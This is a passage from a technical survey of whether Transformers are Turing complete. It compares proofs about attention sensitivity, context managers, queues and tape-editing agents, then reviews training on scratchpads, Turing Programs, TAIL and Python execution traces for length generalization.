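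The proof starts from the fact that the model's vectors are bounded, so all attention scores lie between −S and S for some fixed S. No token's weight can then exceed e^(2S)/n, which is the blurring from the first table. After one layer, the changed token has shifted the vector at position j by at most a constant times 1/j. The next layer averages these shifts over all positions up to n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is about ln n, so the average is about (ln n)/n. Each further layer adds another factor of ln n. The change also alters the attention weights, but this effect is no larger. The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because a Transformer that averages all earlier tokens in every layer reaches it.

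This limits how confidently a model can choose between two tokens. Qiao and colleagues say that a model has confidence c if, at every step, the token it chooses scores more than c above the next best. They call a machine non-tame if there are infinitely many inputs where changing relatively few symbols (at most a constant times n^α, for some α below 1) changes the correct output. Parity is non-tame because flipping any bit changes the answer. Binary increment and arithmetic are also non-tame.

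No fixed Transformer can compute a non-tame machine at every length with any fixed confidence c. The proof takes two long inputs that differ in one symbol but have different answers. Until the first token where the model's outputs differ, it adds the same tokens to both inputs, so the two texts still differ in only one place. At that token, a must score higher than b by more than c in one text, and b must score higher than a in the other. The score of a or b must therefore change by more than c/2 between the texts, but by the sensitivity bound, the largest possible change shrinks to zero as n grows.

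For deep models, this bound is informative only for inputs far longer than any used in practice. With C = 1, the bound for two layers is 0.007 at a thousand tokens and 0.000014 at a million, but for 32 layers it stays below 1 only beyond about 10⁶⁸ tokens. The bound rules out a single model that works at all lengths, but it doesn't explain errors in traces of a few thousand tokens.

Qiao and colleagues also consider models that always choose the highest-scoring token, with no confidence requirement. For arithmetic with one prescribed trace per expression, training has zero probability of finding a model that is right at every length if the trained weights follow a continuous distribution. Suppose every weight is fixed except the constants added to the final token scores. For the model to be right on two expressions that differ in one symbol, the difference between two of these constants must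 lie in a certain interval, which narrows as the expressions get longer. At most one value lies in all the intervals, and a continuous distribution hits a single value with probability zero. The researchers acknowledge that this result doesn't carry over to real training, because computers store weights in finitely many bits.

### How the positive and negative results fit together

Jiang and colleagues have one softmax Transformer that works at every length, whereas Qiao and colleagues prove that such a model fails. Their models differ in several ways:

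| Result | Attention scores | Position information | Precision | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: complete for letter-bounded inputs | multiplied by log n | none | grows with the text | fixed |
| Jiang and colleagues: complete for all inputs | multiplied by log n | fixed list of paired positions | grows with the text | fixed |
| Brösamle and Eckstein: complete up to any chosen bound | multiplied by a slowly growing factor | binary digits | almost constant | grows with the logarithm of the bound |
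| Qiao and colleagues: fails on non-converging machines | bounded | RoPE, which repeats after rounding | fixed | fixed |
| Qiao and colleagues: no fixed confidence on non-tame machines | bounded | RoPE | unlimited | fixed |

Jiang and colleagues make two assumptions that take their model outside the sensitivity bound, and neither holds for ordinary models. First, they include a factor of log n in the attention scores. A score gap of 2 then gives the right token the weight n² / (n² + n − 1), which is 0.999 at a thousand tokens and approaches 1 as the text grows. Second, their model uses a step unit. In the parity trace, averaging shrinks the difference between x > 0 and x = 0 to about 1/n, and the step unit turns it back into a clear yes or no. The sensitivity proof requires that a small change in a layer's input cause only a proportionally small change in its output, which is not true of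 a step unit.

Qiao and colleagues list the theorem by Jiang and colleagues among results that need a different Transformer for each input length. This seems wrong, because the weights in that construction stay the same at every length, while the factor log n and the precision of the calculations grow.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the limits because they build a different model for each bound. The constant C is specific to each model, so the limit on confidence doesn't apply to a family of models whose depth and weights keep growing. At every length, their models round values back to −1, 0 or 1, which keeps the choice between tokens clear.

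Real models have fixed weights, bounded scores and fixed precision, so they are closest to the models that Qiao and colleagues rule out. But real texts are finite, and for any length a computer can process, Brösamle and Eckstein's construction shows that ordinary softmax and 16-bit numbers allow a correct simulation, given enough layers. According to Qiao and colleagues, it remains open whether a fixed Transformer with exact arithmetic, ordinary layers and no confidence requirement is Turing complete. They also prove that fixed, rounded Transformers can carry out any algorithm when a program calls them in a loop and keeps the tape in external memory.

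## One fixed model with a fixed context window

A deployed language model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, and the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The number of possible windows is then finite, though it has about 5.3 million digits, and each window leads to exactly one next token. If nothing outside the window stores any text, each window also determines the next one. A run must therefore either stop or repeat an earlier window and then loop forever.

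*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) describes a fixed model with a fixed context window as equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can compute parity, but none can recognize palindromes of every length. A deployed model on its own is therefore not Turing complete, and proofs that Transformers are Turing complete must apply to a different setup.

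### What the proofs let grow

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as a triple (T, D, C). T is the Transformer, which reads at most N tokens and scores every possible next token. D is the decoding rule that picks one of them. C is the context manager, which also stores the text outside the window. They count a result as Turing completeness only if one such triple handles inputs of every length.

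Of the sixteen works Cui and colleagues survey, fourteen don't meet this standard. Eleven of these assume a window that holds the input and the whole trace. Two need a window as long as the input, and Li and Wang's needs one as long as the tape the simulated machine uses. Twelve of the fourteen also let the precision grow or assume exact arithmetic. Cui and colleagues describe the fourteen as results about a scaling family, in which longer inputs get larger models. They compare this with a 1972 theorem by Savage. It shows that if a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each n some circuit with about T(n)² gates solves it on inputs of length n, but it doesn't show that any single circuit is universal.

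Cui and colleagues credit the idea to a blog essay, Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2024. Akhlaghpour reviewed sixteen papers and concluded that five wrongly claim Turing completeness for their models and that eight reach it by changing essential properties of the Transformer. The two critiques disagree about precision. Akhlaghpour accepts proofs that need more and more digits, because anyone can switch to a longer number format, just as they can buy a computer with more memory.

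### Laptops are finite too

One reply to the whole objection is that real computers have finitely many configurations too. *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (Noosphere89, 2025) defends calling them Turing complete, citing a post from the blog that published Akhlaghpour's essay. The post argues that Turing machines need unbounded memory only in the sense that "memory cannot be bounded by the systems descriptor", meaning the program or rule table. A program that factors numbers stays the same when its owner adds memory, whereas a finite automaton needs a new rule table.

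Commenters on Noosphere89's post objected that every real machine eventually runs out of memory, and that a computer with n bits of storage must halt or loop within 2ⁿ steps. This is true, but it is equally true of every physical device, so it doesn't explain why a laptop seems more powerful than a lookup table. The descriptor test does. Applied to the constructions from earlier sections, it gives mixed results:

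| Construction | What grows with longer runs | What someone has to change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues; Merrill and Sabharwal | window, precision | nothing |
| Jiang and colleagues | window, precision, a multiplier on the attention scores | nothing, if the multiplier counts as part of the arithmetic |
| Li and Wang | window | the position encoding, which contains the memory bound |
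| Li and colleagues | window, size of the vectors | the position vectors and the weights |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | window | the number of layers and their width |

The constructions at the top of the table use the same weights at every length, like a program on a computer with expandable memory. Those at the bottom need a new design for each size, as circuits do. The label "scaling family" covers both kinds, but Savage's theorem is a fair comparison only for the circuit-like ones.

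Akhlaghpour's correction supports this reading. In the first version of the essay, Akhlaghpour argued that any Transformer is easy to simulate with a finite automaton because its window has a maximum length. Akhlaghpour withdrew the argument after two readers pointed out that the weights don't set a maximum, since attention can run over any number of tokens.

Cui and colleagues answer that a longer window usually leaves the parameters unchanged but that nothing guarantees reliable behaviour at the new length, so they count the window length as a property of the model. This argument is strong for trained models, because a trained Transformer may fail on texts longer than those it has seen, whereas a correct program stays correct when its computer gets more memory. It is weaker against the proofs, because their hand-set weights are guaranteed to work at every length.

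A longer context window alone isn't enough for a model that rounds its numbers. Qiao and colleagues proved that a fixed Transformer with rounded numbers can't increment binary numbers of every length, even if it sees the whole text. Adding tape to a Transformer therefore also requires changing its number format. If the model must stay exactly as it is, the tape has to go in the context manager, the only other place for it in the triple.

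### Replacing old text with a summary

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that replaces part of a long conversation with a summary. Cui and colleagues analyse a simple version of this. When the text doesn't fit in the context window, a manager gives the model the first stretch with an instruction to summarize it, replaces that stretch with the summary, and continues. The summary has a fixed maximum length.

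A Turing machine with a constant number of tape cells can simulate a fixed model with a fixed context window. The machine reads the input once from left to right and keeps only the current window on its tape. The scratch space it needs to compute the next token is also constant, because the window and the precision are fixed. Constant-space machines recognize exactly the regular languages, so no system of this kind can check, at every length, whether a string consists of the same block twice, whether it is a palindrome, or whether a written-out binary addition is correct.

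The system also can't add 1 to binary numbers of every length. By the time the model starts its answer, the manager has reduced the input to fewer than N tokens, and the answer depends only on those tokens. The system can therefore give only finitely many different answers, whereas the n-digit binary numbers have 2ⁿ different successors.

In practice, a model may be far from this limit. A 1,000-token summary over a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry about 17,600 bits. It can't preserve a random string with more bits than that, but many tasks need much less memory, including Sudoku, as Brösamle and Eckstein showed with their models. Cui and colleagues note that the number of states in the equivalent automaton can grow exponentially with the window, so a larger model of this kind can still recognize more complicated languages.

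The bound also assumes that the manager stores only the summary and the unread input. Coding assistants can save notes in a file and reopen it later, so this theorem does not cover them.

### A queue and a window of two tokens

Cui and colleagues' other manager treats the text as a queue. At each step, the model reads the oldest N tokens and writes one new token at the end, and the manager deletes the oldest token. The usual sliding window shows the model only the newest N tokens and discards the rest, so it has only finitely many configurations. The queue keeps the tokens beyond the window, and the model reads them later.

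A window of two tokens is enough to increment a binary number. A marker # follows the last digit. The model reads the two oldest tokens and writes a replacement for the older one that may depend on its right-hand neighbour. Three extra tokens, 0′, 1′ and 0c, stand for finished digits, and 0c is a finished 0 that passes a carry to the left.

| Oldest token | Next token | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|
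| 0 | # or 0c | 1′ |
| 1 | # or 0c | 0c |
| 0 or 1 | 0′ or 1′ | the same digit, finished |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | the same digit, unfinished |
| finished digit | anything | the same token |
| # | 0 or 1 | # |
| # | finished digit | a halting token |

Starting from 1011, the queue after each full pass is:

| Pass | Queue |
|---|---|
| start | 1 0 1 1 # |
| 1 | 1 0 1 0c # |
| 2 | 1 0 0c 0c # |
| 3 | 1 1′ 0c 0c # |
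| 4 | 1′ 1′ 0c 0c, then halt |

The result is 1100. For an input such as 111, where the carry runs off the left end, the model uses a second halting token that adds a leading 1. The carry moves one digit per pass, so an n-digit input takes n(n + 1) tokens, or about a million for a 1,000-digit number. This is very slow, but one small model with a fixed rule table gives the correct answer for inputs of every length.

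The queue never gets longer than it was at the start. A Turing machine can therefore imitate any system of this kind with a number of tape cells proportional to the input length, by copying the text and recomputing one token at a time. Cui and colleagues also prove the converse, that every Turing machine that needs only linearly many cells has an equivalent system with a window of two tokens. Most of the proof of the converse comes from *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), which showed that a rule table for pairs of tokens is enough. Cui and colleagues add a proof that a Transformer can store any such table.

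Their Transformer has one layer and uses ordinary softmax, which always gives some weight to both tokens in a two-token window. Suppose the window holds two different tokens a and b, in that order. One attention head returns a mixture of 73% a and 27% b, and another returns 27% a and 73% b. These proportions are fixed in advance, so the feed-forward network can solve for a and b exactly. It has one unit for every possible ordered pair, and the unit for the current pair activates the correct output. With the eight tokens of the increment example, it needs 64 such units. The blurring described in the previous section isn't a problem here because the window never gets longer.

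Linear memory is enough for palindromes and arithmetic, but some algorithms need more than a fixed multiple of the input length. Schuurmans and colleagues remove this limit by letting the model write two tokens for each one that the manager deletes. The queue can then grow, which makes the system Turing complete. Cui and colleagues sketch how to get the same effect from a model that writes one token at a time. The manager calls the model twice on the same pair, with a different control token each time, then deletes the oldest token.

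Schuurmans and colleagues also tested this on a real model. They constructed a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules. A Lag system is an old model of computation that reads a bounded window at the front of a text and appends output at the end. With a single system prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly under greedy decoding. This establishes that the system works on inputs of unlimited length, which a finite number of tests normally can't do. Every step of every run is one of 2,027 situations, and a deterministic model does the same thing each time a situation recurs. The guarantee no longer holds if the serving software introduces any randomness.

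*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that chaining the outputs of existing public models, such as one of Meta's Llama 4 models, is enough for universal computation. It proves the same for language models with random weights, before any training, and concludes that the failures reported in the literature can't be due to inherent computational limits. But if the result holds even for untrained networks, the universality comes from the loop and the storage around the model, and it is no evidence that a model will handle an ordinary prompt correctly.

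### External memory and code interpreters

In Schuurmans's earlier paper, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with unchanged weights and a memory it could read and write, simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The machine's rule table has at most 30 entries, and a set of prompts served as the stored program. In the later paper, Schuurmans and colleagues identify a weakness in this design, which is that it needs regular-expression parsers to manage the interaction between the model and the memory, so some of the work happens outside the model.

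Cui and colleagues consider an extreme case of this worry, in which the context manager can run Python. The system is then Turing complete whatever the Transformer does, even if it writes the same token every time, because the manager could do all the computing itself. In practice the model has to write the program, which is a real test of ability, but for any one computable function a single fixed program is enough. The interpreter's memory then serves as the tape, and the system would be just as Turing complete if something other than the Transformer produced the program.

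This is why Cui and colleagues restrict the managers they analyse. A manager has only its queue, the cells of the window and a constant amount of extra memory, and it may only move tokens and call the model. Under this restriction, the queue experiment shows that the model can apply a rule table without mistakes.

### Agents that edit a stored tape

The agent theorem of Qiao and colleagues falls between these cases. Their agent has a memory that holds a string, a decision Transformer that determines whether to continue, an execution Transformer that carries out one step, and a few simple tools. The tools find a marked place in the memory, replace the text there, check for the end and clean up the output. The tools run in linear time and are the same for every Turing machine, so the machine's rules must be encoded in the Transformers.

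The memory holds the tape, with the machine's state written just before the cell under the head. For the last three steps of the increment run on 1011, leaving out blanks, the agent does the following:

| Step | Memory | Fragment that the tool fetches | Replacement that the Transformer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101[carry]1 | 1[carry]1 | [carry]10 |
| 7 | 10[carry]10 | 0[carry]1 | [carry]00 |
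| 8 | 1[carry]000 | 1[carry]0 | [done]11 |

The memory ends as [done]1100. The fragment consists of the cell under the head, its left neighbour and the state, which the agent writes in binary between two markers. The fragment's length depends on the number of states but not on the tape, so the execution Transformer never has to count or search through a long text. Qiao and colleagues' own result about rounded Transformers therefore does not limit the agent.

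The construction turns any Turing machine into an agent that gives the same output on every input on which the machine halts. The agent's Transformers have a constant number of layers, and their precision depends only on the machine's number of states. The agent runs its loop at most once per machine step, plus one final check. Every time the tool writes, it adds a blank at each end of the memory so the head always has room to move. The memory therefore grows with the running time, even when the machine reuses the same few cells.

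The theorem falls slightly short of Cui and colleagues' standard because the decision Transformer reads the whole memory, so its context window must grow. It only has to detect whether one particular symbol is present, which a rounded softmax can do at any length because the scores of all other tokens round to zero. The gap also looks easy to close, since the decision Transformer could instead read the state from the short fragment.

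Qiao and colleagues compared such a loop with ordinary step-by-step answers from Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air, all open models, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In the single-model condition, the model had one response of at most 1,024 tokens. In the agent condition, the same model chose the next operator, a tool fetched that operator and its two numbers, the model computed the result in a separate call, and another tool wrote it back to memory. For 15/5 + 19/3, the memory first held 3 + 19/3 with the second division still to be done, then the same sum with 19/3 as a finished fraction, and then 28/3. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback.

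At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions it was sometimes no better or slightly worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. The breakdown for GLM over all lengths shows both effects:

| Type of failure | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |
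| Wrong order of operations or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
| All failures | 352 | 216 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |

The limit of 1,024 tokens may have hurt the single responses, although GLM's rarely failed because they were cut off. More importantly, an expression with 30 operators fits easily into the window of any of these models, so the experiment measured reliability and never reached the situation that the theorems are about. Giving the model one small piece of the problem at a time cut GLM's mathematical errors by almost two thirds, but the remaining errors went into the memory, and every later step built on them. The theorem assumes weights that apply the rule table perfectly, and nobody trained these three models to do that.

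## Training models on machine-style traces

The simplest way to make a model apply a rule table reliably is to train it on correct traces. These are easy to generate, because a program that runs an algorithm can also print every state it passes through. It is harder to make the model's traces stay correct beyond the lengths it trained on.

### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues called written steps like these a scratchpad. They fine-tuned language models with 2 million to 137 billion parameters on problems that included the steps. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad first repeats the problem with a carry of 0. The next line has 2 + 5 left to add, a carry of 1 and the answer digit 6. The line after that has nothing left to add and the answer 86.

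The addition models had up to a billion parameters and trained on 100,000 problems with numbers of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, the models that answered directly failed completely, while the models with a scratchpad improved steadily as model size increased. Two extra digits is a small extension, and the researchers tested longer inputs only on addition.

They also tested whether the scratchpad helps only because its training text contains more information than a bare answer. They took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models never trained on scratchpads, so the benefit came mainly from writing the steps down while solving the problem.

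Nye and colleagues then moved from one algorithm to arbitrary Python code. Their trace alternates between the line of code that Python runs and a list of all local variables after it. Take a function that doubles its argument twice in a loop. For the argument 6, the trace has twelve lines of code, and the variable goes from 6 to 12 to 24. The 137-billion-parameter model had to predict such traces for short programs written by people. The researchers counted a program as solved only if the model got the output right for all three test inputs:

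| Training data | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 374 programs | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| the same, plus 17,000 programs that the model wrote itself | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| the same, plus traces of contest entries and 9 million single lines of code | not tested | 26.6% |

With little training data, the traces hurt performance, but results with traces kept improving as the data grew. The model could generate only 512 tokens, so the test covers only the 212 of 500 programs whose traces fit within that limit.

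### Reversed digits and index hints

Addition became the standard test of length generalization, and several groups changed how the numbers are written instead of adding intermediate steps. Reversing the digits puts the units first, so each new digit of the answer depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous column. In the usual order, the model has to begin with the leading digit, which can depend on every carry in the sum.

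Index hints put a letter in front of each digit to mark its place. The model can then find the two digits to add by matching their letters, without counting positions.

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, list how far these formats had carried earlier models, using 576 + 361 = 937 as the example:

| Format | Example | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers the model still adds |
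|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits | 675+163=739 | 7 digits | 7 digits |
| Reversed digits, no position encoding | 675+163=739 | 8 | 9 |
| Reversed digits with random spaces, no position encoding | 6 75+16 3=739 | 10 | 11 |
| Index hints, no position encoding | a5b7c6+a3b6c1=a9b3c7 | 30 | 45 |
| Both, with two special position encodings | a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9 | 40 | 100 |

The result in the last row is impressive, but it required combining four modifications suited to a task in which the digits of two numbers line up. It is hard to see what an index hint would be for sorting a list or finding a route through a network.

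### Copying the whole tape

Hou and colleagues wanted a format that works for any algorithm. In a run of a Turing machine, each tape is a copy of the previous one with a small edit. Their traces, called Turing Programs, therefore write out the whole tape at every step. The compact form that they used in their experiments looks like this for 4324 + 139:

| Line of the trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | the problem |
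| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13: carry 1, answer so far 3 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6: carry 0, answer so far 63 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4: carry 0, answer so far 463 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 and nothing left to add: carry 0, answer so far 4463 |
| 4463 | the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the current column, much as a Turing machine's head marks a cell of its tape. Each new line drops the column the model has just added. The sign ^ means a number has run out of digits.

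This format copies the whole tape at every step, whereas the diff constructions avoid copying because it takes many tokens. Adding two 100-digit numbers this way takes about 16,000 tokens if each character is one token. But the model never has to add up moves or find the latest write to a cell, because the previous line always contains the current tape. Hou and colleagues argue that each edit involves only a few tokens around the head, however long the tape is. Only the copying gets harder with length, so they needed a model that can copy strings longer than those in its training data.

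For this they used Hard-ALiBi, a position scheme from earlier work on copying. It adds a number b(i, j) to the score between the current position i and an earlier position j before the softmax:

b(i, j) = 0 if j > i − m, and −∞ if j ≤ i − m.

An attention score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so a head with m = 3 attends only to the current token and the two before it. In the addition model, six of the sixteen heads in each layer had the values m = 1 to m = 6. The other ten attended to the entire window and received no positional information.

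Such a model can copy a string by matching short pieces of text. The short-range heads encode the last few tokens, and an unrestricted head then finds an earlier occurrence of those tokens and retrieves the token that followed. After writing 43, for instance, the model finds the 43 in the previous line and copies the next symbol. This does not depend on the distance between the two lines, so the same weights can copy a longer line.

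Hou and colleagues trained a twelve-layer model with 150 million parameters from scratch on numbers of 2 to 50 digits, in windows of 500 tokens. During the test, the model kept only the most recent 500 tokens of the trace. This worked because the model needs only the previous line to write the next one.

The window also means that the model never read more text at once during the test than in training, but it had to copy over a distance of about 200 tokens instead of about 100. For numbers longer than roughly 240 digits, the window can't hold both a full line and the place where the model is writing its copy, so this particular model would have to fail.

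| Task | Longest problems in training | Length in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

SGD, the standard method of fitting a model to data, is used here to fit a linear formula with two weights. In each line of the trace, the model takes the last remaining data point, computes the formula's prediction and its error, adjusts the two weights and deletes the point. The trace rounds every number to one of 200 levels between −1 and 1. The first three tasks required exact answers, but for SGD the researchers accepted final weights that were off by up to two levels.

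Nye and colleagues' addition trace already recopied the remaining digits on every line, so copying alone doesn't explain the jump from two extra digits to fifty. The position scheme probably matters a lot. Hou and colleagues also tried the same traces with ordinary ALiBi, rotary encoding and no position encoding, and they credit the combination of Hard-ALiBi and Turing Programs for the strong generalization to longer numbers. Even with that combination, results on the longest numbers varied considerably between five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

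### Random Turing machines, one step at a time

Three arithmetic tasks and SGD are narrow evidence for the word "universal" in the title, so Hou and colleagues also generated ten random Turing machines, each with five states and fifteen symbols, which gives 75 rules. The model trained on tapes of up to 50 cells. Given a tape, it had to write the transition and the next tape, and it did so almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training.

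This experiment tested a single step. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors might accumulate over many steps, but note that the error was virtually zero in many cases. The machines are typical by construction, so extension might still work much less well for some unusual machine. In this experiment, each machine's rules also had to be trained into the weights, so a new machine requires a new training run.

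### What the copying theorem covers

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about what such traces make possible. They state it in RASP, a small programming language from 2021 for operations that a Transformer can carry out. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. For a given machine and a given n, there is a RASP program whose number of lines is proportional to n. It simulates the machine correctly for a number of steps exponential in n on every input without a repeated n-gram, provided that two conditions hold:

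- The machine never produces a tape with a repeated n-gram.
- The head never leaves the cells that hold the input.

The first condition comes from the copying method. If a piece of text occurs twice in a line, the model can't use it to determine which occurrence to continue from. Random strings over a large alphabet rarely contain such repeats, but binary strings soon do. There are only 64 binary 6-grams, so every string of 70 or more binary digits repeats at least one, and a row of eight 1s also repeats one.

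The binary-increment machine breaks both conditions, because its hardest inputs are rows of 1s and its head always steps onto the blank after the last digit. Hou and colleagues suggest padding the input with random tokens, which would fix the second problem by giving the head room. Longer inputs without repeats still need a larger n and therefore a longer program, so the theorem describes a growing family of programs, as Brösamle and Eckstein's does.

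The theorem also does not cover training. Hou and colleagues found it encouraging because of a conjecture that Transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs that do no arithmetic on positions. Kraus and colleagues, however, count repeated copying among the obstacles to length generalization, for reasons the next section explains.

### Programs that print their own execution

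Hou and colleagues trained a special model from scratch, whereas Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, took an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept its ordinary position encoding, and changed only the training text. For their method, TAIL (Turing machine imitation learning), they wrote a Python program that solves each task and prints what it is doing as it runs. The printed text follows the run exactly and contains no mistakes.

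Binary search illustrates the text's three properties. The task is to find −5259 in a sorted list of eleven numbers by repeatedly comparing it with the middle one and discarding half of the list.

| Interval | Numbers that the trace copies out | Comparison | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | all eleven, and the target | number 5 is 3514, too large | 0 to 4 |
| 0 to 4 | −5957, −5259, −4195, −2263, 1289, and the target | number 2 is −4195, too large | 0 to 1 |
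| 0 to 1 | −5957, −5259, and the target | number 0 is −5957, too small | 1 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | −5259, and the target | number 1 is −5259, equal | stop, answer 1 |

Linear transition means that the trace lists every step in the order the program runs it, with loops and branching searches flattened into one sequence. The model therefore doesn't have to guess missing steps.

Atomic state means each step is small. Hua and colleagues define a step as one program operation that contains no loop, such as halving the interval once.

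The memory fetcher copies the data each step needs to the start of that step. In the second row, the five remaining numbers appear again right before the comparison. Without this copy, the model would have to find the right number far back in the text and compare it in the same forward pass.

A TAIL trace only loosely resembles the steps of a Turing machine, because a machine step touches one cell while a TAIL step may copy a list of any length. In this example, ordinary binary search reads only four numbers, but the trace copies nineteen, plus the target each time. For long lists, the trace copies about twice as many numbers as the list contains, which cancels the speed advantage of binary search.

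### How far TAIL extends

Hua and colleagues tested eighteen tasks from eight types of algorithm, including long division, bubble sort, shortest routes and the 0–1 knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each task had a short, a medium and a long range of problem lengths, and most had 100,000 training samples and 500 test problems per range. In the main experiment, the model trained only on short problems. For binary search, the short range was lists of 5 to 20 numbers and the long range was lists of 41 to 70. Across all tasks, the longest test problems were 1.7 to 5 times as long as the longest training problems.

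On the addition task, the researchers also trained the model on reversed digits and on index hints:

| Training text | Medium range (31 to 40 digits) | Long range (41 to 50 digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Index hints | 34.5% | 24.0% |
| Reversed digits | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| TAIL | 92.5% | 86.5% |

This comparison puts the older formats at a disadvantage. Hua and colleagues use numbers of random length that may contain a decimal point, so the digits no longer line up neatly, and the older formats include no intermediate steps. Those formats had also worked best with special position encodings, which an off-the-shelf model doesn't have. Still, adding decimals is an ordinary task, and the older formats failed at it.

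The next experiment left out one part of TAIL at a time, using one task of each type. These are the accuracies in the long range after training on short problems:

| Type of algorithm | Untrained model | No atomic states | No linear transition | No memory fetcher | Full TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38.6% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Enumeration | 36.8% | 69.0% | 58.8% | 63.6% | 92.6% |
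| Iteration | 17.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% | 67.6% | 84.4% |
| Divide and conquer | 13.6% | 71.0% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| Recursion | 3.0% | 32.0% | 30.8% | 84.8% | 87.0% |
| Dynamic programming | 13.0% | 61.0% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 71.8% |
| Greedy | 3.4% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 30.8% | 62.0% |
| Backtracking | 4.0% | 61.4% | 62.8% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Removing small steps sharply reduces length generalization everywhere. Hua and colleagues conclude the same about the other parts, but this isn't quite true of the memory fetcher. Removing it made a difference of one to two points in three of the eight rows, about what chance would produce with 500 test problems. In dynamic programming, the family that includes the knapsack problem, the model did slightly better in the long range without the memory fetcher or the linear transition.

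The full method also becomes less accurate as problems get longer. Between the medium and long ranges, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 71.8% in dynamic programming and from 91.8% to 62.0% in the greedy task. Even the long problems are short by the standards of ordinary software. The knapsack task, for example, has a length of 2 to 3 in training and 6 to 8 in the long range.

### Comparison with a reasoning model

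DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as Qwen2.5-7B. On a task that involves comparing numbers, it wrote 1,461 tokens on average and was right 51.2% of the time. The TAIL model wrote 1,455 tokens and was right 90.0% of the time, so longer answers don't explain its higher accuracy.

In one of the paper's examples, R1 was asked to spell an 89-character sentence backwards. It split the sentence up in several ways, expressed doubt about its results, discussed what a line of Python would do, and finally wrote an answer with a stray space. The TAIL model numbered the 89 characters and built the reversed sentence one character at a time, copying the intermediate result on every line.

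Of course, the TAIL model had trained on this kind of problem and R1 is a general model. Hua and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-7B on an equal number of R1's own correct solutions:

| Training text | Short range | Medium range | Long range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's solutions | 72.2% | 67.2% | 61.8% |
| TAIL | 98.0% | 94.2% | 90.0% |

The paper calls the decline with R1's solutions sharp, but it is 10.4 points, compared with 8.0 for TAIL. Most of the gap between the two already exists in the short range. On this task, the evidence is strong that a program's trace is easier to learn from than R1's reasoning, but fairly weak that it generalizes better to longer problems.

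A bare symbolic trace did about as well as one with connecting sentences such as "Let's perform the binary search step by step".

### Adding a few long examples, and what TAIL leaves unsolved

Hua and colleagues also replaced some of the short training problems with longer ones, keeping the total number the same. With eight short problems to one medium and one long, performance on almost all the tasks that had lagged soon reached a high plateau in the longer ranges. Needing few long problems is useful in practice, since long traces are the most resource-intensive part of the training data. But this setup no longer tests length generalization, because the model was trained on problems of every length in the test.

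The researchers name several limits. Training on one task, such as a dynamic-programming problem, did little for other tasks of the same type. The method needs a deterministic algorithm that someone can write down, which rules out open-ended reasoning. Some closed models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, already solved these tasks well without any such training. TAIL narrowed the gap between open and closed models, but the paper doesn't establish how the closed models learned to solve these tasks.

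### Python traces at larger scale

Other groups followed Nye and colleagues' route and trained models on the execution of ordinary code. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, collected more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. They compared three ways of recording a run, and these correspond closely to the constructions in the theory:

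- The full scratchpad lists all variables after every line, like copying out the tape.
- The compact scratchpad lists only the variables that changed, like a diff.
- The dynamic scratchpad keeps no history. The model sees the current state, writes the next one, and the old one disappears, much as in a summarized trace.

On CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, models trained on the compact form answered 79.7% of the programs correctly, compared with 78.7% for the full form, 73.3% for the dynamic form and 49.3% for models trained to answer directly. The dynamic form did worse because its state has to contain everything the model needs to continue. In a loop over the letters a, b, a, the model can't tell from the value a alone whether the loop is at its beginning or its end, so the researchers had to add a loop counter. Finding a character in a string was also harder, since the model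 had to count from scratch each time.

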